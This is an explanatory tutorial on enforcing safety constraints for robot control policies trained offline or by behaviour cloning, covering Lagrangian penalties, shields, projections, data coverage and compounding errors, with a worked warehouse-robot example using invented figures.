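# Enforcing safety constraints on decision policies trained from logged data or imitation

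## What the constraint methods do, and what changes when training is offline

Safe reinforcement learning trains systems to do a task well while keeping within stated limits. For example, a delivery drone has to reach the address without hitting buildings. Most of the field's methods were developed for agents that learn by trial and error, but many of the systems people now want to constrain learn from records of what human operators or older controllers did. These systems take no actions of their own until they are deployed. The field has three main ways to keep an agent within limits: penalizing violations during training, blocking unsafe actions with a shield, and projecting each action to the nearest safe one. How well each method carries over to a system trained from records depends on what input the method needs.

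A *state* is the situation a system is in, and an *action* is what it does next. A *policy* is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. After each action the environment returns a *reward*, a number that scores how well the task is going. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, distinguish reward from *value*, the total reward expected from a state onwards, because a state with a poor immediate reward can still lead to higher rewards later. A second number, the *cost*, counts safety violations, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the *budget* is the highest expected cost per episode that the operator accepts.

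Here is a constructed example, with invented figures. A warehouse robot reaches a point where its aisle crosses another. It can cross fast, cross slowly or wait, and each arrival at the crossing counts as one episode. The log of past crossings looks like this:

| Action | Times in the log | Collisions | Observed collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross fast | 400 | 20 | 5% | 10 |
| Cross slowly | 100 | 1 | 1% | 7 |
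| Wait | 5 | 0 | 0% | 2 |

### The constrained problem

The standard way to write down "do well, within limits" is to maximise expected reward subject to a ceiling on expected cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost of taking action a in state s at step t, and d is the budget. The expectation is over all randomness, including the policy's own choices. Researchers call this setting a constrained Markov decision process, where "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many authors also discount later steps, which does not affect the argument here.

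Suppose the warehouse operator sets a budget of 2 collisions per 100 crossings, and assume the log's collision rates are accurate. The best policy then crosses fast a quarter of the time and slowly the rest. It collides in exactly 2% of crossings and earns 7.75 on average.

That solution shows the weakness of limiting only the average, because a quarter of the crossings still carry a 5% risk, which the slow ones offset. A *state-wise* constraint is a limit that must hold at every step. If the operator said that no single action may carry more than a 2% risk, crossing fast would be ruled out, and the best available reward would drop to 7. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing the constraint and find that this trade-off holds more generally. Formulations that require safety with probability one usually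 achieve more safety and less reward than averaged ones.

The right kind of limit depends on the harm. A limit on the average suits gearbox wear, where damage adds up, but poorly suits collisions with people. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) count state-wise constraints among the most common in real applications, such as driving and robot manipulation, and among the hardest to meet. Most offline methods instead constrain the expected total, including five of the six that Wachi and colleagues list.

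State-wise constraints are hard to enforce partly because the method has to look ahead. A robot can be within every limit now and already be moving too fast to stop before the crossing. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a state *feasible* only if some policy, starting there, can satisfy the constraint at every future step. Randomness adds to the difficulty. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that in a random environment the cost at any one step is itself random, possibly without an upper bound, so strict satisfaction at every step is often impractical. Researchers then limit the expected cost at each step instead, or require the limit to hold with high probability.

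The two kinds of constraint are equivalent when the budget is zero, as it is in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Costs cannot be negative, so an expected total of zero rules out a violation at any step.

### Where the policy comes from

Online reinforcement learning obtains a policy by trial and error. The agent observes the state, acts, sees the reward and the next state, and adjusts the policy, many thousands of times. It has to explore, meaning that it must sometimes take actions that look inferior. Gammelli and colleagues explain that an agent that always picks the same action in a given state learns nothing about the alternatives and has no basis for improving. Exploration causes safety violations during training, but it also lets researchers measure them. For example, they can run the current policy for a thousand crossings and count the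 collisions.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, uses supervised learning instead of trial and error. It trains a model on demonstrations by minimising a loss that measures how far the model's action is from the demonstrator's in each recorded state. It uses neither reward nor cost. A clone that reproduces the proportions in the warehouse log crosses fast about 79% of the time and collides in 21 of every 505 crossings, about 4.2%, because it copies the behaviour that led to the collisions along with everything else. That collision rate assumes that the clone stays in the situations the log describes. Gammelli and colleagues describe how small prediction errors can add up until the system drifts into states that the demonstrations rarely or never contain, where its errors grow.

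Offline reinforcement learning also works from a fixed log, but it uses the recorded rewards and tries to do better than whoever produced the data. If trained only to maximise reward, the warehouse robot would learn to cross fast every time, raising its average reward from the clone's 9.3 to 10 and its collision rate from 4.2% to 5%. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) identify the main technical obstacle as distribution shift, in which the learned policy may meet combinations of state and action that the dataset barely represents. A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the *behaviour policy*, the one that chose the actions in the log. Keswani and colleagues formulate this closeness as a separate constraint alongside the cost limit, so an offline learner has to satisfy both. Tuning a language model on a fixed set of human preference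 judgements is a similar kind of training, since the model cannot try out its own answers while it learns.

### Penalties, shields and projections

A *Lagrangian penalty* adds the constraint to the training objective. Training maximises expected reward minus λ times expected cost, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily cost counts against reward. The algorithm raises λ while the policy's expected cost is above the limit and lowers it while the cost is below. Part of the method's appeal is that an ordinary learning algorithm can run on the combined signal with little change, because, as Wachi and colleagues note, reward and cost both add up over steps.

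In the warehouse, the critical penalty (the multiplier) is 75 per collision. At that penalty, crossing fast is worth 10 − 75 × 0.05 = 6.25, and crossing slowly is worth 7 − 75 × 0.01, which is also 6.25. A slightly lower penalty makes "always fast" the best policy and a slightly higher one makes it "always slow", which helps explain why multipliers tend to swing back and forth. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes how later work used a feedback rule from control engineering to damp these swings. It also cites a proof by Paternain and colleagues that, under mild conditions, the penalized problem with the right multiplier has the same optimal value as the constrained one, so in principle the method sacrifices no performance. When training ends, the multiplier disappears, and any caution it produced remains only in the policy's parameters.

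A *shield* acts while the system runs. It uses a model of the environment and a specification of what counts as unsafe to permit only actions after which the system can still stay safe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a drone flying among buildings in wind. In one empty grid cell, both available moves could end with the wind pushing the drone into a wall, so the shield classes the cell as dangerous and blocks earlier moves that could lead there. A shield can give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and replace the choice when necessary. Where no action is entirely safe, a probabilistic shield permits those whose risk stays below a threshold. All of a shield's guarantees depend on its model, so it offers no protection against hazards the model leaves out.

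*Projection* suits actions that vary continuously, such as a speed or a steering angle. It replaces an action that violates the constraint with the nearest one that satisfies it. If the policy proposes crossing at 2 metres per second and the constraint allows at most 1.2, the robot crosses at 1.2. Projection requires a constraint that can be evaluated for any state and action, and for most physical limits that again means having a model of how the system moves. A shield that overwrites unsafe actions can do nearly the same thing by choosing a substitute close to the original. Both are types of *safety filter*, a run-time component that checks a policy's action and changes it if needed.

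### What changes with a fixed log

Much of safe reinforcement learning deals with preventing harm while the agent explores. An offline learner does not explore, so, as Wachi and colleagues observe, its training poses essentially no risk. The remaining task is to make the finished policy safe in use, and the methods for doing this differ in what they take as input.

A safety filter takes a state and a proposed action as input. Schoellig and colleagues describe such filters as independent of the control policy, and Könighofer and colleagues similarly note that a shield's safety specification does not depend on what the agent is learning to achieve. The same filter can therefore work with a cloned policy, an offline learner or a hand-written controller. An agent that trains online behind a shield experiences its corrections and can adapt to them. A policy trained from a log has had no such practice,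 so an override can leave it in a situation that the log does not contain. A sound shield will still keep it safe there, but the policy may perform its task badly.

A training penalty requires something much harder to get, the expected cost of the current policy, every time it adjusts the penalty weight λ. Online, the algorithm can run the policy and measure its cost. Offline, it has to estimate that cost from data collected by a different policy. The usual estimator is a *critic*, a network that predicts the total future cost of taking a given action in a given state. Keswani and colleagues stress that critics trained on finite data contain errors, and these errors directly affect λ. If the critic predicts too little cost, λ falls too early and the real system exceeds its cost budget. If it predicts too much, λ keeps climbing and the robot stays stopped at the crossing. *Q-learning Penalized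 Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that offline policies typically turn out either unsafe or overly cautious, and attributes both outcomes to biased value estimates where the data has gaps.

Off-policy algorithms, which are only partly offline, also provide indirect evidence. They keep collecting new data but also learn from old data produced by other versions of the policy. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) notes that they struggle to satisfy cost constraints, and that most safe reinforcement learning still relies on data from the current policy. Some of this difficulty comes from unconstrained exploration, which offline learners don't do. Some comes from unreliable cost estimates, which offline learners also have and cannot correct by collecting new data.

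Such an estimate may rest on very little data, as the warehouse log shows. For a policy that always crosses slowly, the estimated collision rate is 1%, based on a single collision. A second collision would have doubled it. For a policy that always waits, the estimate is zero, based on five cases. How far to trust that estimate depends on *coverage*, the degree to which the log represents what the new policy will do.

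Imitation learning can use a training penalty, as reinforcement learning can, but it then also needs an estimated cost. *OSIL* (2026), for example, adds a cost critic to a behaviour-cloning loss. Designers can also combine methods. The system in *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* uses a Lagrangian-style penalty during training and a projection at run time.

The filter's independence also depends on where its model comes from. If the warehouse engineers know the floor plan, the braking distance and the top speed of everything else that moves there, they can build the filter without using the log. If they have to fit the model to the same 505 crossings, the filter won't reliably protect against situations the log doesn't cover.

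## Checking what the logged data can support

The warehouse log has a column for collisions, but many real logs have no such column, and others have one that contains only zeros. This is worth checking before picking a method, because penalties, shields and projections all need a definition of a violation, and most offline methods also need examples of violations.

### Labels for violations

If the log records a safety cost for every step, an offline learner can use it directly. If it doesn't, the easiest fix is to write the constraint as a formula over things the log does record. For example, an engineer can use logged positions and speeds to work out how close the robot came to people, define a violation as "within half a metre of a person", and calculate the missing costs afterwards. This fails when the log lacks the relevant variable, or when nobody can state the rule. *Learning Shared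 Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates. People take that rule for granted, forget to specify it, and find it hard to formalise when they try.

Their alternative is *inverse constraint learning*, which infers the constraint from demonstrations by someone who obeyed it. The method also needs the reward function. It treats an action as probably forbidden if the demonstrator passed it up for a less rewarding one. Suppose a warehouse operator always crossed slowly, for a reward of 7, when crossing fast would have earned 10. A rule against crossing fast would explain that choice. The operator never waited either, but that isn't evidence of a rule against waiting, because waiting earns only 2.

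Many constraints fit the same demonstrations. The operator may have been obeying a speed limit for the whole warehouse, a limit at crossings, or a limit that applies when someone is nearby. Kim and colleagues call the problem ill-posed because there is no clear way to choose between constraints that differ only in states the demonstrator never visited. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an offline method by Quan and colleagues that searches for patterns of behaviour with a higher reward than the demonstrator's. Each such pattern must contain at least one forbidden combination of state and action, but the comparison doesn't identify which one.

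In practice, these methods often choose the strictest candidate and forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. Kim and colleagues reduce this problem by using demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment, which cover more states and so leave fewer behaviors forbidden by default. Their sufficient condition for identifying the constraint exactly requires as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs, each of whom could have earned more reward by violating the constraint. Meeting that condition on a floor of 1,000 cells with three actions would take 3,000 demonstrators. Kim and colleagues therefore aim for a policy at least as safe as the demonstrator, and prove that their procedure approaches this as it runs for more rounds. Each round trains a new policy under the current guess at the constraint, which usually requires a simulator.

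Even a successful inference may recover a different rule from the one the demonstrator had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers the *backward reachable tube* rather than the *failure set*. The failure set contains the states in which the violation has already happened. The tube also includes the infeasible states, from which a violation is unavoidable. A driver who never hits a tree also never enters a state where hitting one is inevitable, so avoiding either set produces the same demonstrations.

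That is convenient for a run-time filter because the tube already includes the look-ahead that state-wise constraints require. But the tube also depends on how the demonstrator's vehicle brakes and steers. A constraint learned from an empty warehouse robot that stops within half a metre would be too permissive for the same robot carrying a heavy load.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) infers constraints from purely safe demonstrations. The method fits a model of the system's motion to the demonstrations and uses it to generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. It treats these as synthetic violations, because a good demonstrator would otherwise have taken them. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints more accurately than existing offline methods, and the policies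 trained on those constraints were safer. However, the method relies on demonstrators being close to optimal. If an operator crosses slowly out of habit, it would infer a speed limit that doesn't exist.

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) also skips the inference, by collecting cautious demonstrations separately from high-performing ones. Its policy imitates the high performers, but only through state-action pairs that the cautious demonstrations contain. This is deliberately the strictest constraint, so it works well only if the cautious demonstrators were varied enough to include some efficient behaviour. The guarantee of zero visits to unsafe regions, with high probability, applies to an ideal policy that obeys the restriction exactly, whereas the working system has to estimate the permitted region with a classifier.

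### Violations, near misses and recoveries

A log can record a cost for every step and still not show which actions are costly. If every recorded cost is zero, a critic that predicts zero cost for every action fits the data perfectly. The Lagrange multiplier then falls to zero, and the constraint no longer affects training.

Small samples are nearly as bad. The warehouse robot waited five times without a collision. If waiting caused a collision one time in ten, the robot would still get through five waits without one 59% of the time. To rule out a collision rate above the operator's 2% limit with 95% confidence, the log would need to contain 149 waits and no collisions.

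Near misses help because they are more common than collisions and do less damage. But they are only useful if the log records safety as a matter of degree, such as the closest distance to another object. If it records only "collision" or "no collision", a pass at two centimetres looks the same as a pass at two metres.

Recoveries show what to do after something has gone wrong. If the operator always drives down the middle of the aisle, the log contains no example of steering back from the shelves. A policy trained on this log will sometimes still drift towards the shelves, because it copies the operator imperfectly.

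Zhang and colleagues point out that the method by Quan and colleagues needs data from policies that may break the constraint, and that such data can be difficult or unsafe to gather. Some fields already have such data. Seo and colleagues note, for example, that driving datasets include fast, risky manoeuvres alongside cautious ones.

Research benchmarks contain many more mistakes and corrections than most working logs. For one set of experiments in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Li and Tewari (2023) trained three agents for each task with different penalties on cost, ran each for 1,000 episodes with random noise added to its actions, and pooled the results. A log built this way should contain plenty of both. A log of a year's routine operation by trained staff probably won't, so benchmark scores are likely to overstate how well an offline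 method will do on it.

### Actions that the log never records

Suppose the robot can also reverse out of the crossing, but no operator in the log ever did this. Reversing is harmless in one warehouse, but in a second, otherwise identical warehouse, it sends the robot over the edge of a loading ramp. Operators who never reverse produce the same data in both warehouses.

A training method that uses only the log must return the same policy for both warehouses, or the same distribution over policies if training involves chance. A policy that ever reverses at the crossing is unsafe in the second warehouse, while one that never reverses there gives up an action that is harmless and perhaps useful in the first. So no method can both permit the action and guarantee safety from the log alone, even if the log included many more crossings by the same operators.

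Determining whether an unrecorded action is safe requires information from outside the log, such as a floor plan, a physical model, or an assumption that similar actions have similar effects. Without any of these, the cautious default is to rule out every action the log doesn't contain, which is roughly what offline methods do when they keep the new policy close to the behaviour policy. But in a state the log never reached, this default rules out every action, including stopping.

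### Coverage of a policy that meets the budget

It follows that the log should contain the behaviour of at least one policy that is good enough to deploy. Researchers measure this with a ratio of visit frequencies. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define the *concentrability coefficient* of a policy π as

$$C^{\pi}=\max_{s,a}\ \frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}$$

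Here μ^π(s,a) is the share of the policy's steps that would be spent taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less, and μ_D(s,a) is the share of the log made up of the same state-action pair. A coefficient of 1 means that the log matches the policy exactly. A coefficient of 100 means that some pair is 100 times as common under the policy as in the log. The coefficient is infinite if the policy produces a pair that never appears in the log.

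In the warehouse example each episode is a single decision, so the coefficient depends only on how often the policy chooses each action:

| Policy | Observed collision rate | Average reward | Concentrability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cross fast | 5% | 10 | 1.26 |
| Cross fast a quarter of the time, otherwise slowly | 2% | 7.75 | 3.79 |
| Always cross slowly | 1% | 7 | 5.05 |
| Always wait | 0% | 2 | 101 |
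| Always reverse | unknown | unknown | infinite |

The log covers the best policy within the 2% budget reasonably well but covers the most cautious-looking policy very badly. The coefficient is harder to calculate in longer tasks, because a policy's actions also determine which states it reaches, and predicting those states requires a model of the environment.

Data that covers one good policy is enough for some methods but not for others. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) showed that, in offline learning without constraints, a learner can do as well as any policy the data covers if it is pessimistic about whatever the data covers poorly. This pessimism steers the learner away from poorly covered behavior.

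Constraints make this harder. Hong and colleagues analyse a *primal-dual* method, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier as it improves the policy. A deliberately pessimistic cost estimate could make a safe policy appear over budget and push the multiplier up unnecessarily, so the method needs a reasonably accurate cost estimate for every policy it passes through. Their proof therefore assumes that the log covers every candidate policy, although they measure coverage with an average of the ratio, which is less demanding than the maximum.

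In the warehouse example, this could go wrong if the multiplier overshoots 500 per collision. Waiting would then become the best action, and the algorithm would have to determine from five crossings whether to lower the multiplier.

Hong and colleagues left the weaker assumption, coverage of a single policy, to future work, and later algorithms need only that. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) requires coverage only of an optimal policy when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Ko and colleagues extend this to general function classes such as neural networks. Their algorithm weights each logged transition by how much more or less often the new policy would visit it, so expected reward and cost become weighted averages over the log. Because the weights are capped, the algorithm never has to evaluate behaviour that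 the log can't support.

The weaker coverage assumption comes with other requirements:

- The learner must know an upper bound on the optimal policy's coefficient, and nobody can read that off the log without knowing the optimal policy.
- The value functions of all candidate policies must lie within what the critic can represent. Otherwise the algorithm can settle on a solution that looks optimal and isn't.
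- The covered policy must be an optimal one. Covering some mediocre policy that happens to meet the budget is not enough for this proof.
- The result is only nearly within budget. The possible overshoot is proportional to the coefficient and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so a coefficient 20 times as large takes 400 times as much data for the same guarantee.

An operator can correct for the overshoot by training to a tighter budget than the real one. Hong and colleagues prove, under their own stronger coverage assumption, that this can give exact compliance with little extra data.

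Both proofs also require that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. No such policy exists when the budget is zero, as for collisions with people, because cost can't be negative. The usual remedy is to raise the budget slightly above zero, and the guarantee then applies only to the raised budget.

Ko and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated tasks with balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots. It was the only method in their comparison whose average cost stayed within budget on every task. Its cost averaged 30% of the budget, but its normalised reward was only 0.30. Plain behaviour cloning on safe trajectories scored 0.52 and averaged 82% of the budget, but it exceeded the budget on at least one task. In similar tests, the practical version of Hong and colleagues' algorithm incurred 3.4 times the permitted cost on a task where a ball runs between two boundaries, compared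 with 0.86 times for the newer method. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method works with sparse data, because the logs came from several agents trained to different cost limits and so had unusually broad coverage.

### How a clone's errors add up

Behaviour cloning doesn't estimate cost, so its coverage problem is different. The log fully covers the demonstrator's behaviour, so coverage lasts as long as the clone keeps to that behaviour.

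Take a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same state, and a clone that would act differently in a fraction e of the states the demonstrator visits. Start both in the same situation and expose them to the same chance events. Until they first disagree, they pass through identical states. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most the probability that the demonstrator is, at step t, in a state where the clone would act differently. Adding this up over an episode of T steps gives at most Te. If they never disagree, the clone violates the constraint only when the demonstrator does, so

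$$P(\text{clone violates})\ \le\ P(\text{demonstrator violates})+Te$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and 500 steps, the added risk can be as high as 50%. If disagreements were independent from step to step, the chance of at least one would be 39%, so the bound is fairly close to the chance of a departure, though it overstates the chance of harm when most departures are harmless. Using this bound to keep the added risk to at most one percentage point would require the clone to disagree in no more than one state in 50,000. The error rate has to be measured on demonstrations that the clone did not train on.

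*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on total cost. If each step costs at most 1, the clone's expected total exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²e, which grows with the square of the episode length T. The extra factor of T appears because a clone that has gone off course can incur cost at every remaining step. In the same example, this bound allows 250 extra violations out of a possible 500. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that the excess cost does grow this fast on some problems.

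They also show that the growth is no faster than linear if the demonstrator could quickly repair any single mistake. That result, however, uses the error rate in states the clone itself visits. Their algorithm, DAgger, keeps this rate low by letting the clone act, asking the demonstrator what to do in the states it reached, and retraining on the answers. Someone who has only a fixed log cannot do this.

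For over a decade the quadratic bound was a standard argument against purely offline imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that it describes one way of training and analysing a clone, and that a better one exists. They train with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises the clone according to how low a probability it gave the demonstrator's actual choice. For a deterministic demonstrator, the shortfall in total reward is then at most about

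$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where n is the number of demonstrated episodes, R is the largest possible total reward, and |Π| is the number of different policies the model could represent. The episode length enters only through R. If an episode ends at the first violation, the total cost can't exceed 1, and applying the same bound to cost means that the added risk falls in proportion to the number of demonstrations, however long the episodes are.

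This is consistent with the earlier bounds, which take the per-step error rate as given, whereas Foster and colleagues bound the error over whole episodes directly. Their result requires a model that can represent the demonstrator's policy and that uses the same parameters at every step. The result is weaker for demonstrators who act randomly, because quadratic growth can then return, and human operators are rarely consistent. It also doesn't give usable numbers for large models. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has a log|Π| of about 11 million, so the formula gives no guarantee without millions of demonstrations. The result is more useful as a prediction about scaling, which the experiments support. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the cloned policies worse.

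When actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor torques, a clone almost never outputs exactly the demonstrator's action. It therefore disagrees in nearly every state, and the bound of Te gives no useful guarantee. Small differences matter if they grow, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that they can, even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially fast. For some of these systems, if a clone is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state, its error in use exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. The result holds for any algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations, including offline reinforcement learning.

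The proof again uses two systems that the learner doesn't have enough data to tell apart. Each system has its own demonstrator, whose way of steering would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate the demonstrator. Any smooth policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two systems, where small errors then grow at every step.

This is a worst case, and ordinary tasks can be much easier. The walking robot in Foster and colleagues' experiments also has continuous actions, but the policies cloned for it did not get worse as the task got longer. Simchowitz and colleagues also identify ways to avoid the exponential growth, such as using a less simple policy. Examples are a policy that commits to several actions at a time (*action chunking*) and a *diffusion policy*, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise. In their simulation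 of a hard but stable system, ordinary cloning went badly off course, a diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in blocks of four or eight did better still. If the system may be unstable, no choice of policy or algorithm avoids the exponential growth in general.

Chunking carries a safety risk, since a robot partway through a block of eight actions doesn't react to someone who steps into the aisle. The alternative is to collect better data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works, even in some unstable systems, if the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the normal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both chunking and deliberate exploration during data collection. In the warehouse, the operator would occasionally steer off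 the centre line and then correct back to it, preferably in an empty aisle.

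## Adding a Lagrangian penalty to offline training

To set a Lagrangian penalty correctly, an algorithm has to estimate how far the current policy exceeds the safety limit. If the limit applies to single actions, the logged data is usually enough for this. If it applies to the total cost of an episode, the algorithm has to predict what would happen if the current policy were deployed.

### Limits on single actions

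Suppose the warehouse operator is training a clone and wants it to stay below 1.2 metres per second at the crossing. Let g(s,a) be the amount by which action a exceeds the speed limit in state s, or zero if it doesn't. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a'\sim\pi}\big[g(s,a')\big]$$

where D is the log. The first term is an ordinary cloning loss. The second is the average excess speed of the actions the policy would choose in the logged states. Since g depends only on the state and the proposed action, the algorithm can calculate it exactly, even for actions that no operator ever took. It can keep raising λ until the excess is close to zero, without a critic or a simulator.

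An early example is ChauffeurNet, a driving model that Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo described in 2018. It learned to predict a human driver's next positions, and its designers added losses for predicted positions that overlapped another road user or left the road. They could calculate both losses from the recorded scene. Because good drivers rarely collide or leave the road, the designers also shifted some recorded trajectories off course so that training would include cases where the added losses applied.

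This kind of check covers only the states used in training. A clone that reaches other states may speed up again, and the average excess can be small even when a few excesses are large. If the robot can evaluate the limit while it runs, as it can with a speed limit, a projection can enforce the limit at every step. The training penalty then mainly helps make corrections rare.

Collisions are harder to penalise, because the log shows only what followed the operator's action, not what would have followed a different one. *OSIL*, the imitation method with a cost critic, replaces g with the critic's prediction of total future cost. A hand-set weight balances this term against the cloning loss, so the method does not target a particular budget. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, every positive weight has a corresponding budget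 that gives the same best policies. But to find the weight for a given budget, the algorithm needs to estimate the policy's cost.

### A game between the policy and the multiplier

Le and colleagues proposed one of the first algorithms for finding the weight from a log alone. They treat training as a game between two parts of the algorithm, one choosing the policy π and the other the multiplier λ. Written for a task that maximises reward, both work on the same quantity, the Lagrangian:

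$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(G(\pi)-d\big)$$

R is the policy's expected total reward, G is its expected total cost and d is the budget. The policy maximizes L for the current λ, while the multiplier λ minimizes L, which leads to the usual rule for raising and lowering λ. At an equilibrium, no change to the policy alone can raise L and no change to λ alone can lower it, and the policy earns the most reward available within the budget.

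The algorithm approaches the equilibrium in rounds:

1. **Learn a policy for the current multiplier.** The algorithm replaces each recorded reward r with r − λc and runs *fitted Q iteration*. This starts with an arbitrary function Q(s,a) and computes a target for every logged step, r − λc + γ max Q(s′,a′). Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over next actions a′, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Ordinary regression fits a new Q to the targets, and the procedure repeats. The resulting policy takes the action with the highest Q.
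2. **Estimate that policy's cost.** *Fitted Q evaluation*, which Le and colleagues introduced, repeats the regression with two changes. The target uses only the cost, and it uses the action the policy would take next instead of the best one: c + γQ(s′,π(s′)). Averaging the final Q over starting states, with the policy's own first action, estimates the policy's total cost. A separate run does the same for reward.
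3. **Update the multiplier.** The algorithm raises λ if the estimated cost exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, up to a fixed cap.
4. **Decide whether to stop.** The algorithm averages the policies and multipliers from all rounds so far and estimates how much either side could still gain by deviating. It stops when this gap is small.

The output is a *mixture* of the learned policies. At the start of each episode, the system picks one at random and follows it to the end.

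The procedure takes a lot of computation because every round requires two runs of offline reinforcement learning and four of policy evaluation (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

### The warehouse example, round by round

In the warehouse an episode is a single decision, so the value of each action is its reward minus λ times its collision rate. λ starts at 0 and, after each round, changes by 1,000 times the policy's collision rate minus the 2% budget, with the subtraction done first. (Le and colleagues' main algorithm changes λ by multiplication, but they also describe an additive version like this one.) Crossing fast is three percentage points over budget, so it raises λ by 30. Crossing slowly is one point under, so it lowers λ by 10.

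As calculated earlier, the two crossings tie at a multiplier of 75, so the policy crosses fast in the first three rounds, with λ at 0, 30 and 60. At 90 it switches to slow, and λ falls to 80 and then 70, where fast becomes the best action again. After that the algorithm repeats a cycle of four rounds:

| Multiplier | Best policy | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Always fast | +30 |
| 100 | Always slow | −10 |
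| 90 | Always slow | −10 |
| 80 | Always slow | −10 |

One policy in four crosses fast, so as the rounds accumulate, the mixture approaches the best solution found earlier, which crosses fast 25% of the time and earns 7.75. The Lagrangian also equals 7.75, which is 6.25 for either crossing plus 75 × 0.02 = 1.5 for the budget term.

The cycle also shows why the algorithm needs mixtures. If it kept only the policy from the final round, the robot would either collide in 5% of crossings or earn a reward of only 7. Users who want a single policy can choose one by its estimated reward and cost, as Le and colleagues suggest. Here they would choose "always slow", which earns 0.75 less reward than the mixture.

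### What the guarantee requires

Like the proofs described earlier, this one assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget. It also assumes that the solution can be a mixture of policies. Without these assumptions, the best penalised value may not equal the best constrained value, and the game may have no equilibrium.

The remaining conditions are that the log covers the states and actions that any sequence of candidate policies could reach, and that the networks can represent the exact result of each regression step. The first is a stronger form of the coverage conditions described earlier.

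Even then, the guarantee allows some overshoot, part of which comes from errors in fitted Q evaluation. The bound multiplies the regression error by the square root of a coverage coefficient and by

$$\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}$$

With γ = 0.99, a horizon of roughly 100 steps, this factor is about 1,000. In the worst case, a small error in predicting each step can therefore become a large error in the total cost of a long episode.

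The method worked well in Le and colleagues' own tests. In the first, an agent crossed an 8-by-8 grid with holes in it. The log contained 5,000 runs of a policy that followed the shortest path with random mistakes. The learned policy was allowed to fall into holes at most about 75% as often as the logged policy. It met that limit and reached the goal more often than the logged policy did.

The second test was a simulated car race with raw images as input and separate limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre. The log held about 94,000 steps. The final mixture met both limits, although several early rounds broke the braking limit. A simpler offline method, trained once at each of the same multipliers, did not meet the limits acceptably, and small changes in the multiplier changed its behaviour a lot. As with many research benchmarks, both logs came from policies with deliberate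 randomness.

### When the estimated cost is wrong

The warehouse calculation used a collision rate of 1% for slow crossings, based on one collision in 100. Suppose the true rates really are 5% for fast, 1% for slow and zero for waiting. A log of 100 slow crossings would still contain exactly one collision only 37% of the time. The table shows the policy the algorithm would approach with different logs, if its estimates for the other two actions were correct:

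| Collisions in 100 slow crossings | Chance of such a log | Final multiplier | Policy | True collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 60 | 40% fast, 60% slow | 2.6% | 8.2 |
| 1 | 37% | 75 | 25% fast, 75% slow | 2.0% | 7.75 |
| 2 | 18% | 100 or more | Always slow | 1.0% | 7 |
| 3 | 6% | 167 | 67% slow, 33% wait | 0.67% | 5.33 |

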